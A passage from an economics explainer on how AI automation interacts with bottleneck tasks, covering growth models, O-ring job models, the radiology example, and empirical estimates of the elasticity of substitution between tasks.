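If machines learn each task only from data on that task, the economy approaches full automation whenever σ is no greater than 1/η. With η at 0.2, the value in the paper's illustrations, σ can be as high as 5, so the result covers all complements and many substitutes. Suppose σ were below 1 and automation stopped. The Baumol effect would keep making labour more expensive relative to capital, and machines would keep improving at the remaining human tasks as people produced more data on them. Eventually, automating the next task would be cheaper than having people do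 it, so automation would resume.

Complementarity therefore helps bring about full automation in this model. When σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, capital concentrates in the tasks that machines already do well. Those tasks then produce more data, the others fall behind, and some are never automated. Wages rise without limit in this case, whereas they stagnate under full automation.

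Full automation takes a very long time if capital is fixed. The share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to

*t*^(−η/(1−η)),

where *t* is time. At η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the elapsed time must become 16 times as long for the human share to halve. If the formula already applied in year 20, when people did 10 percent of the tasks, they would still do 5 percent in year 320. Machines could do much of this work, but at the going price of compute people would do it more cheaply. In one illustration, automation slows down after about 95 percent of the tasks. If workers can move freely, the largest gains come after that point, so the slow tail would delay them.

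Data that are useful for several tasks can help automate the tasks that lag behind. Farboodi and colleagues show that the economy approaches full automation at any σ if data from each task help automate every other task, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks. This can be slow, however, because a core of closely related tasks may automate quickly and attract most of the capital, while little of its data reaches the rest of the economy.

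When they let capital accumulate, income instead becomes infinite in finite time, even if σ is below 1. More output produces both more data and more machines, and each makes the other more useful. By the time income becomes infinite, the economy is fully automated. The proof assumes that all tasks are alike and that machines learn each task only from that task's data. They describe this simplification as largely cosmetic for the explosion in output, but say it matters for the share of tasks that machines do. Since no task in the model is especially hard to automate, the proof does not show how long a hard last task could delay the explosion.

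### Feedback between technologies

In Restrepo's model, higher output does not buy more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy with this kind of feedback. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, so that better software might help engineers design chips, and higher output pays for more research. But ideas also become harder to find. Growth explodes if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh this.

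*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which builds on their work, measures the strength of such a loop as the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 percent better algorithms make AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capable systems speed up the improvement of algorithms by 0.5 percent, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself if the combined strength of all the loops, including the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, exceeds 1. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a single one close to zero makes the whole loop weak, even if the others are large.

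Feedback also raises growth unevenly, with most of the increase coming close to the threshold for an explosion. In a simple case, long-run growth is proportional to 1/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the total strength of the feedback and rises from zero in step with automation. Growth doubles at *x* = 0.5, quadruples at 0.75, is ten times as high at 0.9 and explodes at 1. Davidson and colleagues find that doubling long-run growth takes more than half of the automation needed for an explosion. Since the effects are also slow at first, modest growth is a poor guide to how near the threshold is.

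Applying the rule requires data from AI companies, and little of it is public. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a tentative calculation, measuring capability by an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Acceleration would sustain itself only if one more point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply that the gain per point has been around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and it has been rising.

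### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is supposed to remove bottlenecks elsewhere, but it also consists of many tasks, so the same reasoning applies to it. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, discussed this in 2025. If AI speeds up only some research tasks, the rest limit the pace of discovery. By the CES formula for perfect automation, if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for 80 percent of research costs and nothing else changed, research would become five times as productive at σ = 0.5 and only twice as productive at σ = 0.3.

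In AI research, the remaining human task may be judging which ideas are worth trying. A laboratory could run a million more AI agents and gain little if the same few people still had to judge the ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers shortages of computing power for training new systems and for running existing ones. The strength of a loop can therefore change over time, and an acceleration that sustains itself today may die out once a scarce input starts to limit progress.

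Automating all of research would not guarantee an explosion either, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Even fully automated research can slow down if ideas become harder to find. Systems might also become better at improving algorithms but hardly any better at the work that most of the economy needs.

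### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) collected the wider arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They start from the fact that an economy can use its output to build more AI workers, whereas human populations grow slowly whatever the economy does. Doubling both workers and machines doubles output even with unchanged technology. The additional workers also produce ideas that everyone can use, so output eventually more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a short period would cause a large jump in output.

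That jump matters for the bottleneck argument because it does not require full automation. The earlier calculation gave a 72-fold rise for 95 percent automation with workers free to change tasks. If that rise took 15 years, growth would average 33 percent a year, which is explosive even though people would still do the other 5 percent of the tasks. If nobody changed tasks, growth over the same 15 years would average 9 percent a year.

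Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that most were unlikely to be decisive. They did not rule out bottlenecks, and their open questions included physical limits on production and the speed of automation. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

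### What each model assumes about the last tasks

| Model | Assumption about the last tasks | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, third path | Machines can never do them, and σ is below 1 | Growth falls to the rate at which people improve |
| Bara | Machines can never do some physical ones, and σ is 1 | Growth continues more slowly than compute, and labour keeps a share of income |
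| Restrepo | Each has a finite cost in compute, and compute grows without limit | Output grows as fast as compute, or faster if compute also does research |
| Korinek and Suh | Their complexity has a maximum | Automation is complete and wages collapse |
| Korinek and Suh | More complex ones always exist, and automation is slow enough | Wages can rise forever |
| Farboodi and colleagues, fixed capital | Machines keep learning them from data | The human share of tasks falls very slowly towards zero |
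| Farboodi and colleagues, growing capital | They are no harder than other tasks | Income becomes infinite in finite time |
| Davidson and colleagues | Enough research is automated to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas | Growth explodes |

Nobody has measured α for nursing a confused patient or running a kindergarten class, so there is no direct evidence for any of these assumptions. But they lead to different predictions about work that people still do while other work becomes cheap. In Restrepo's model, the price of such work rises until compute is used to do it, and the wages of the people who do it stop rising. In Jones and Tonetti's third path, the price keeps rising, and no amount of spending on machines brings it down.

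## Bottleneck tasks inside a single job

Growth models usually assign each worker to one task at a time. Most real jobs combine many tasks, so a worker who no longer has to do one of them can immediately spend the time on the others, without retraining or moving house. A bottleneck task within a job can therefore raise the pay of the worker who does it, at least for a while.

### Kremer's O-ring model

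The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one of them, the O-rings that sealed its joints, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production processes that can fail in this way. He defined a worker's quality at a task, *q*, as the percentage of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Leaving aside capital and scale, the expected value of the product is

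*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Ten tasks at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35. Perfecting one of them raises the product to 0.39, and perfecting nine raises it to 0.9. Perfecting the tenth then adds 0.1, more than two and a half times what the first improvement added.

Kremer was writing about workers rather than machines, and he assumed that firms cannot replace quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Firms with good workers in nine tasks then bid the most for a good worker in the tenth, and skilled people end up working together. Small differences in skill also compound. Ten workers with a skill level of 0.95 produce 72 percent more value than ten at 0.9, which Kremer thought could help explain the enormous pay gaps between countries. In a version with successive stages, the best workers do the last ones, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. Rembrandt,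 for example, let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, but painted the face and hands himself.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, applied the idea to automation in 2015. He argues that making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

Multiplying qualities is the same as setting σ to 1 in the CES function, so these tasks are not complements in the growth models' sense, which requires σ below 1. Economists call them quality complements because doing one task better raises the value of doing the others better. Kremer's version still has a hard ceiling, since no task can be done better than perfectly. If a person does one of ten tasks at 0.9, the product cannot exceed 0.9, even if the other nine are perfect.

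### Gans and Goldfarb's model of a working day

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give all the tasks to one worker with a fixed amount of time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, sets out its simplest form. The job has *n* tasks, the worker has *h* hours, and the quality of a task is *a* times the hours spent on it. A firm can rent a machine that does one task at quality θ for a price *r*. If it automates *k* tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the other *n* − *k*, and output is

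θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n*−*k*).

Suppose an analyst spends two hours each on gathering data, building a forecast and explaining it to a client. Two hours of work give each task a quality of 1, and output is the product of the three qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine gathers the data, the analyst can spend three hours on each remaining task, which raises its quality to 1.5. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

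| Machine quality (θ) | No task automated | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 | 8 |

A machine half as good as the analyst still raises output when it takes over one task, because the break-even quality is 0.44 times the analyst's. A machine as good as the analyst triples output when it takes over two tasks, entirely because the analyst can then spend six hours on the third.

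The first of Gans and Goldfarb's three results is that the return to automating a task depends on which other tasks are automated. With machines of quality 2, automating the forecast raises output by 3.5 if the analyst does everything else, and by 7.5 if a machine already gathers the data. It lowers output by 4 if machines already do both other tasks.

The second result is that firms may adopt machines in bundles even though machine quality improves smoothly. Let a unit of output sell for 1 and let each machine cost 2. Without machines the firm has 1 left to cover the analyst's pay and its profit. With machines it has the following:

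| Machine quality (θ) | Left after renting one machine | Left after renting two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 1.4 | 1.15 | 1.88 |

The firm rents no machines until quality reaches 1.29. Then it rents two at once, and output jumps from 1 to 5. Renting only one machine would not be profitable until quality reached 1.33. Low adoption in such a job is weak evidence that the machines are far from useful.

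The third result is that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the automated tasks multiply the value of the work the worker still does. In the example, the most the firm would pay the analyst is the amount left after rent, minus what it could earn with three machines and no analyst. If the product's price stays the same, this maximum rises from 1 to 1.88 at a machine quality of 1.4 and peaks at 6 at a quality of 2. It then falls to 2 at a quality of 3 and reaches zero at about 3.2, where the firm does as well without the analyst.

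The decline at the end is a feature of the example, but Gans similarly warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the firm's alternative to the worker improves too. A reader's comment under *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* more bluntly tells white-collar workers that they will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not".

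The size of the focus effect depends on how much extra time improves the work. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating the first task with a machine as good as the analyst would raise output by 50 percent instead of 125 percent. For some tasks, a second hour adds nothing, so the firm might have the analyst serve more clients instead of serving each one better. Whether the firm still needs as many analysts then depends on how many clients there are.

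### Why adding up exposure scores misleads

If AI can do two of the analyst's three tasks, the job's exposure score is 67 percent. If the tasks were separable, meaning that automating one had no effect on the value of the others, two thirds of the job would disappear. But when the tasks' qualities multiply together to determine output, an analyst with the same score can be three times as productive and earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the exposed tasks overstate displacement in such jobs.

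Higher pay per analyst does not guarantee that firms will employ more analysts. Suppose that output per worker triples and the price falls to a third. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 73 percent more and firms need 42 percent fewer workers. If it is 1.5, customers buy about five times as much and firms need 73 percent more workers. Exposure scores contain no information about demand, so they alone cannot show whether employment will rise or fall.

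Exposure scores can also understate the risk to a job. Long-haul truck drivers mostly drive, and other people often do the loading and logistics. Management consultants combine seven or eight tasks and usually get a much higher score. But firms have more reason to invest in replacing drivers, because automating driving saves a whole salary, while automating one of a consultant's tasks does not. According to the essay on Gans and Goldfarb's model, trucking and warehousing are therefore more endangered than many highly exposed office jobs.

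It also matters how much expertise the automated tasks required. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for expertise but not for labour, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks and left the expert work. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that Klein Teeselink and Carey tested a similar distinction on hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries, and found that only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted stagnant wages and job losses. Postings for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1 percent overall, so exposure scores contain some information about demand for labour, but they can't identify which of those occupations will suffer.

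The analysis so far takes the boundaries of the job as given. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of the job. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* explains that when separation costs little, AI takes over part of the job and the human role narrows. Firms can also combine the remaining tasks in new ways, or rearrange production so that AI carries out several consecutive steps. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a bundle can protect a top job while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears.

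### Thinly staffed tasks

AI can relieve a bottleneck without automating anything if it lets more people do the scarce task. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model tools that change which tasks workers can perform with the skills they have. Workers choose among these tasks based on wages. In the model, total productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few people do, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. As tools improve, productivity and inequality can therefore move in the same direction at one stage and in opposite directions at another.

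The CES function shows why thinly staffed tasks matter so much. Suppose a hospital laboratory has ten people taking samples, ten analysing them and one signing off results, with equal weights and σ at 0.5. A tool that doubles the productivity of the sample-takers raises output by 4 percent. A tool that lets three of the sample-takers switch to signing off results, and do it as productively as the specialist, raises output by 143 percent.

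In a second model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that using AI takes expertise. When more people have that expertise, productivity gains are larger and wage inequality rises less. In either model, training can determine how much a given AI system adds to output.

### Radiology

Radiology is the standard example of a job that has survived despite a high AI exposure score. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". A year later the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, US regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Yet American radiology residencies offered a record 1,208 places that year, and average pay was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, before adjusting for inflation. *Three Ways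 to Think About AI and Jobs* puts average pay higher, at about $570,000, and reports that the number of radiologists has risen by 17 percent since 2016.

The O-ring explanation is that reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on other activities, including supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. By Amdahl's formula, instant reading would let such a radiologist handle at most 1.56 times as much work. But 36 percent is probably too low for a radiologist whose main job is reading. A commenter on the article pointed out that the study counts meals and personal time as part of the working day, and that much of the remaining time goes to teaching or interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do.

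A simpler explanation is that AI has not yet taken over much of the reading. Most of the models look for a single finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. By one 2024 estimate, 48 percent of radiologists use AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun piloting or using it reported a high degree of success. Stable employment while machines only assist with a few kinds of scan does not show what will happen once they automate the task. Licensing and liability rules also keep a doctor in charge of most scans, which is one reason Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, considers radiology a poor guide to other occupations.

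Growing demand for scans could explain the employment figures even if reading were the whole job. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and at Vancouver General Hospital this raised radiologists' productivity by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Waiting times for X-ray reports from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also became faster in those years, so digitisation was not the only cause. Works in Progress found no layoffs of radiologists from digitisation.

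The radiology figures show that machines can beat specialists on a benchmark for years without reducing employment or pay. To establish that the focus mechanism is the reason, researchers would need to know how radiologists divided their time before and after adopting AI, and whether the remaining work improved. Payroll data are not enough. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that two jobs with identical pay records can differ in hours worked and in the mix of tasks.

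Radiologists at iKang, a Chinese company, did little except read scans. The company runs more than 150 check-up clinics, mostly for employers who buy annual examinations for their staff, and a general physician combined the radiologists' findings with the patient's other results. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang had AI mark suspicious areas first and moved most of the human review to 16 regional centres. The number of radiologists fell from 400 to 160, while the volume stayed at about 8 million images a year. At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, by contrast, the radiology staff grew by 55 percent over a decade.

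iKang estimates that AI cut reading time by about half. Even if the radiologists did nothing but read, that would reduce the number needed only to 200. The rest of the reduction presumably came from pooling scans across clinics, keeping the more experienced doctors and paying bonuses for extra reading. Those who stayed earn more than before, and the company reports fewer missed diagnoses, though these are its own figures and it changed several things at once. iKang used the time that AI saved mainly to have each doctor read more scans, and since the number of scans did not grow, it needed fewer doctors.

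## Estimates of how easily tasks substitute for one another

Nobody has measured σ between the tasks that AI may take over and the tasks that would be left to people. Economists have measured it for broader categories, such as capital and labour, the products of different industries, and workers with and without degrees. Most estimates for production lie between 0 and 0.7. A few lie far above 1, but these mostly measure how easily one worker or machine can replace another at the same task, rather than how easily one task can replace another.

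The more AI improves, the more the value of σ matters. In the earlier example, AI became infinitely productive at cognitive labour worth a third of GDP while all other inputs stayed fixed. The table also includes smaller improvements, using the CES function with four values of σ.

| Productivity gain in a third of the economy | Output at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
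| 2 times | 1.14 times | 1.20 times | 1.25 times | 1.28 times |
| 10 times | 1.19 times | 1.43 times | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 1.19 times | 1.49 times | 3.6 times | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.19 times | 1.50 times | 5.9 times | 64 times |
| Infinite | 1.19 times | 1.50 times | 38 times | No limit |

If productivity only doubles, output rises by 14 to 28 percent, whatever the value of σ. If productivity rises a thousandfold, output could grow by a fifth or become 64 times as large, depending on σ. Economists estimate σ mostly from modest changes in prices and wages, then apply those estimates to changes as large as those in the lower rows. The ceiling on output matters less as σ approaches 1. At 0.9, output can never exceed 38 times its original level, but a thousandfold rise in productivity brings it to only 5.9 times that level.

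### Capital and labour

Economists have studied capital and labour more than any other pair. They look at how much more machinery firms use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume. (A value of 1 gives Zeira's product formula, which economists usually call the Cobb-Douglas function.)

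Gechert and colleagues attribute the high average to three problems. Estimates close to 1 are more likely to be published, as the Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* explains. Some studies compare countries, which differ in many ways besides wages. Others ignore the firm's decision about capital, which in theory is to add machines until the last one only just pays for itself. Gechert and colleagues predict statistically that studies without these problems would average about 0.3, a figure that depends on their judgement about which methods are sound. In a 2019 draft, they attribute at least half of the difference between the two averages to publication bias.

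*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) starts from individual factories instead. When wages rise, each factory uses more machinery per worker. Customers also switch to products from factories that need few workers, because those products become relatively cheaper. An early draft shows that the overall elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity inside factories and the price elasticity of demand. Demand gets more weight when factories differ widely in how much machinery they use. For example, if the elasticity is 0.4 inside factories and 4 for demand, and demand has a weight of 5 percent, the overall elasticity is 0.58.

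For US manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ is between 0.5 and 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. In 2014, they had reported a stable 0.7, and substantially higher values in less-developed countries. So even for one pair of inputs, estimates of σ vary with the country and the model used to interpret the data. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 study by Young, who found about 0.4 to 0.5 with a formula that includes materials as well as capital and labour.

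### Why σ between tasks is probably lower

Jones and Tonetti treat all of these figures as upper bounds on σ between tasks, because data on capital and labour combine two effects. In their model, higher wages make human tasks more expensive, so firms use slightly less of them relative to machine tasks, and σ measures only this response. Higher wages also lead firms to automate some tasks that people used to do, and machines replace people completely in those tasks.

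Suppose machines do half of all tasks and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital. If σ is 0.3 and no tasks shift between workers and machines, machinery per worker rises by about 3 percent. If machines also take over another 0.5 percent of all tasks, machinery per worker rises by about 5 percent. An economist who saw only the totals would report an elasticity of 0.5.

σ lies further below the measured figure the longer firms have had to automate. Within a year they may automate hardly any new tasks, so the two numbers would be almost the same. The upper bound also applies only to the average across tasks. Some pairs of tasks can be much closer substitutes than capital and labour are, as a video call and a site visit may be for an architect.

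If the true upper bound is 0.3, as the meta-analysis suggests, σ between tasks could be as low as 0.1. Perfecting a third of the economy would raise output by only 5 percent if σ were 0.1, but by 158 percent if it were 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range.

Income shares offer a rough check on σ. If σ were 1 and all tasks were equally important, capital's share of income would equal the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. With σ above 1, improvements in machines would have raised capital's share even more. This is weak evidence that σ is below 1, because the task shares come from ChatGPT and because new human tasks, which the model leaves out, could also have kept capital's share down.

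### Substitution between sectors

Baumol's argument was about sectors, and estimates of σ between sectors depend on what economists count as a sector's output. Using US data since 1947, Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi found in 2013 that σ was about 0.85 when they sorted households' final purchases into agricultural goods, manufactured goods and services. It was close to zero when they instead traced how much value each sector had added to those purchases.

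A shirt in a shop contains the work of cotton farmers, factory workers and shop staff. A customer can buy fewer shirts and more haircuts but can't order a shirt with more cotton-growing and less retailing. Tasks are more like these contributions than like finished products, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for tasks.

In a 2017 study of what US industries buy from one another, Enghin Atalay similarly found that σ between different materials was close to zero. For example, a carmaker cannot make up for expensive glass by using more rubber. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, whose work on sectoral shocks matters for the next section, assume similarly low values.

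Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri asked in 2021 how much of the long shift from farming to services was due to prices. They used household surveys from the United States and India and post-war data from 39 countries. Their estimates of σ between sectors are below 1, but rising incomes explain most of the shift. People spend more on services as they get richer, even when prices stay the same. The growing share of spending on healthcare or education is therefore not a clean measure of the Baumol effect. AI can also move spending towards human tasks in two ways, by making other things cheaper and by making people richer.

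### The pandemic as a test of remote work

The highest estimate comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett asks what would happen if AI took over all work that people can do from home on a computer. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify the tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and it labelled 34 percent of them as remote.

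In 2020, about a third of US workers switched to working from home. GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and Barnett thinks much of the drop could reflect the millions of people who stopped working. He argues that output should have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were strong complements. He fitted a CES function to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, though he warns that the exact value should be taken "with a huge grain of salt".

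He also looked for comparable pairs. A review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labour found that most were between 1 and 3, and that correcting for publication bias raised the figure to about 4. He chose 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound because studies often assume that value for food and other goods. His two scenarios both assume that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people it displaces move to in-person tasks. GDP doubles in the scenario with a value of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold in the one with a value of 10.

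The lower result depends heavily on how many displaced workers move to other tasks. With a thousandfold increase in remote workers and σ at 0.5, output rises by about 90 percent if half of the displaced workers move and by 51 percent if none do. If σ is 0.3 and half of them move, the gain is about 50 percent.

One of critics' two main objections to the method is that the pandemic was a poor experiment. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and government spending kept the economy going. Above all, most people changed where they worked, not what they did. Accountants did the same work from home, while nurses and builders still went to work. Data from 2020 therefore show how well people can do office work at home, but not whether more accounting can make up for less nursing. Barnett himself adds that GDP statistics may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors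 replaced appointments with video calls.

He also considers that σ might be low and that many more tasks might be doable remotely than his classification suggests. He thinks the conclusion would still hold, because AI would then have more work to take over. But the size of the gain would change a great deal. He cites Dingel and Neiman's estimate that jobs people can do entirely from home receive 46 percent of US wages. If AI perfected tasks with a 46 percent cost share and nobody changed tasks, output would rise by 85 percent at a σ of 0.5 and by 30 percent at 0.3. A tenfold rise at 0.5 would require a cost share of 90 percent.

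The comparison with skilled and unskilled labour has the same weakness as the one with capital and labour. A graduate can work in a warehouse, and an experienced worker without a degree can often do a graduate's job. A σ of 4 between these groups partly reflects people taking over one another's tasks, so σ between the tasks themselves is probably lower. It could even be below 0.5, since Atalay's estimates for materials are close to zero.

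The other objection is that σ can change drastically outside the range that economists have observed. Suppose a town offers online courses and evening classes, and students like them equally. An online course takes three hours of remote work and one hour of in-person work, while an evening class takes one hour of remote work and three in person. With 400 hours of each kind of work, the town can offer 100 online courses and 100 evening classes.

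| Remote hours | In-person hours | Online courses | Evening classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 800 | 400 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 400,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

In the first three rows, every four extra hours of remote work add one course, and four extra in-person hours would do the same. The total stops at 400 courses once there are no evening classes left to replace with online ones, because every online course still needs an hour in person. Someone who estimated σ from only the first three rows would conclude that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes and predict about 100,000 courses in the last row instead of 400.

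The example is extreme, but every economy has some products that need little in-person work and others that need a lot. As remote work becomes cheaper, people buy more of the first group, and the economy looks flexible for a while. A high σ measured at today's prices is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if remote work increased a thousandfold. Barnett's figure of 12.9 would be unreliable for this purpose even if the pandemic had been a perfect experiment.

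His assumption about which tasks AI will take over has better support. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a working paper by Gregor Schubert, who found that firms that embraced remote work early are adopting AI faster and relying less on new remote hires. This suggests that remote tasks are easier to automate, but not that remote tasks can replace in-person tasks.

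### Evidence from firms that use AI

Some firms have already replaced freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks the spending of thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025, using data from Ramp, an expense-management platform. The share of spending that went to online labour marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

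Because these totals do not show that AI caused the decline, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before the release of ChatGPT with firms that had not. Among the heaviest users of freelancers, AI spending rose by about 3 cents for each dollar that freelance spending fell. In the next group, it rose by 30 cents. The figure for the heaviest users may be closer to 5 cents, because Stevens reports that AI's share of their spending rose by 0.8 percentage points while freelancers' share fell by 15 points.

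The savings may also be smaller than they look. The heaviest users spent an unusually large amount on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later drop in that spending could be a return to normal. The data also leave out spending on other AI suppliers, such as Google, and the pay of engineers who set up and maintain AI systems.

Stevens could see what firms spent but not how much finished work they received, so the ratio of 3 cents to a dollar is not an elasticity. If firms get the same amount of work for 3 cents as they used to get for a dollar, σ between this work and everything else is zero. If they get 4.5 times as much, σ is 0.3. With σ above 1, they would have bought so much more of the cheaper work that their spending on it would have risen. The result is therefore consistent with AI easily replacing a freelancer at a task while the task itself remains a complement to the rest of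 the firm's work. But total spending on AI grew far beyond what these firms had ever paid freelancers, so they clearly use it for other things too.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied both effects together. They used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to identify the employees who develop AI applications at each firm and what those applications do. They measured how closely each application's description matched the tasks of each occupation. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's relative demand for the related skills fell by 2 percent.

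The effect of exposure on an occupation's employment depended on how the exposure was spread across tasks. A basic customer service chatbot affects almost everything a service agent does. Software that files expense reports removes one task and leaves employees more time for the others. Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cuts an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated the exposure is in a few tasks raises the share by about 7.5 percent.

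Firms that adopt AI might have grown or changed their workforce anyway. To address this, the researchers used the fact that firms tend to hire from the same universities every year. If Boston University starts producing more AI graduates than Wharton, a bank that usually hires from Boston University can adopt AI more cheaply than one that usually hires from Wharton, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

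The overall effect on employment was small. Within firms, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. But firms that adopted AI grew faster, and highly paid, exposed occupations are more common in those firms, so these occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation had little exposure but lost employment share because restaurants and similar employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

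Hampole and colleagues do not report a value of σ between tasks. The benefit of concentrated exposure shows that workers can usefully spend more time on their remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts the same result when σ equals 1, so this finding cannot establish whether σ is below 1. Hampole and colleagues' data end in 2023 and mostly cover AI from before the spread of systems like ChatGPT.

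Even the elasticity between AI and labour at a single task may not be a fixed number. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Scale* that automating a task often has a fixed cost, such as training or adapting a model. Suppose a factory must pay $100,000 to adapt a vision system that then inspects parts for 1 cent each, while a person costs 10 cents per part. The system pays off above about 1.1 million parts. If wages rise by 10 percent, the threshold falls to 1 million, so only factories that inspect between 1 and 1.1 million parts switch to AI. A wage increase causes a lot of substitution if many factories are just below the threshold and hardly any if few are. Estimates from large firms may therefore be misleading for small ones, and any estimate may become misleading once training gets cheaper.

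### Whether σ rises in the long run

Most of these estimates describe firms that choose among existing methods and products. Over decades, firms can build new factories and researchers can invent methods that need less of the scarce input. In a model Charles Jones published in 2005, each method of production has a low elasticity, but researchers keep discovering new methods with different mixes of inputs. If the quality of their ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few ideas are far better than the rest, the economy behaves in the long run as if σ were 1. A thousandfold gain in a third of the economy would then multiply output by 10 instead of raising it by 19 percent.

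But capital and labour are not the same as tasks, and the evidence for such a high long-run value is weak. Oberfield and Raval compared factories that had presumably had years to adapt to local wages, and still found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000, even though firms have had more than two decades to find new uses for cheap computing.

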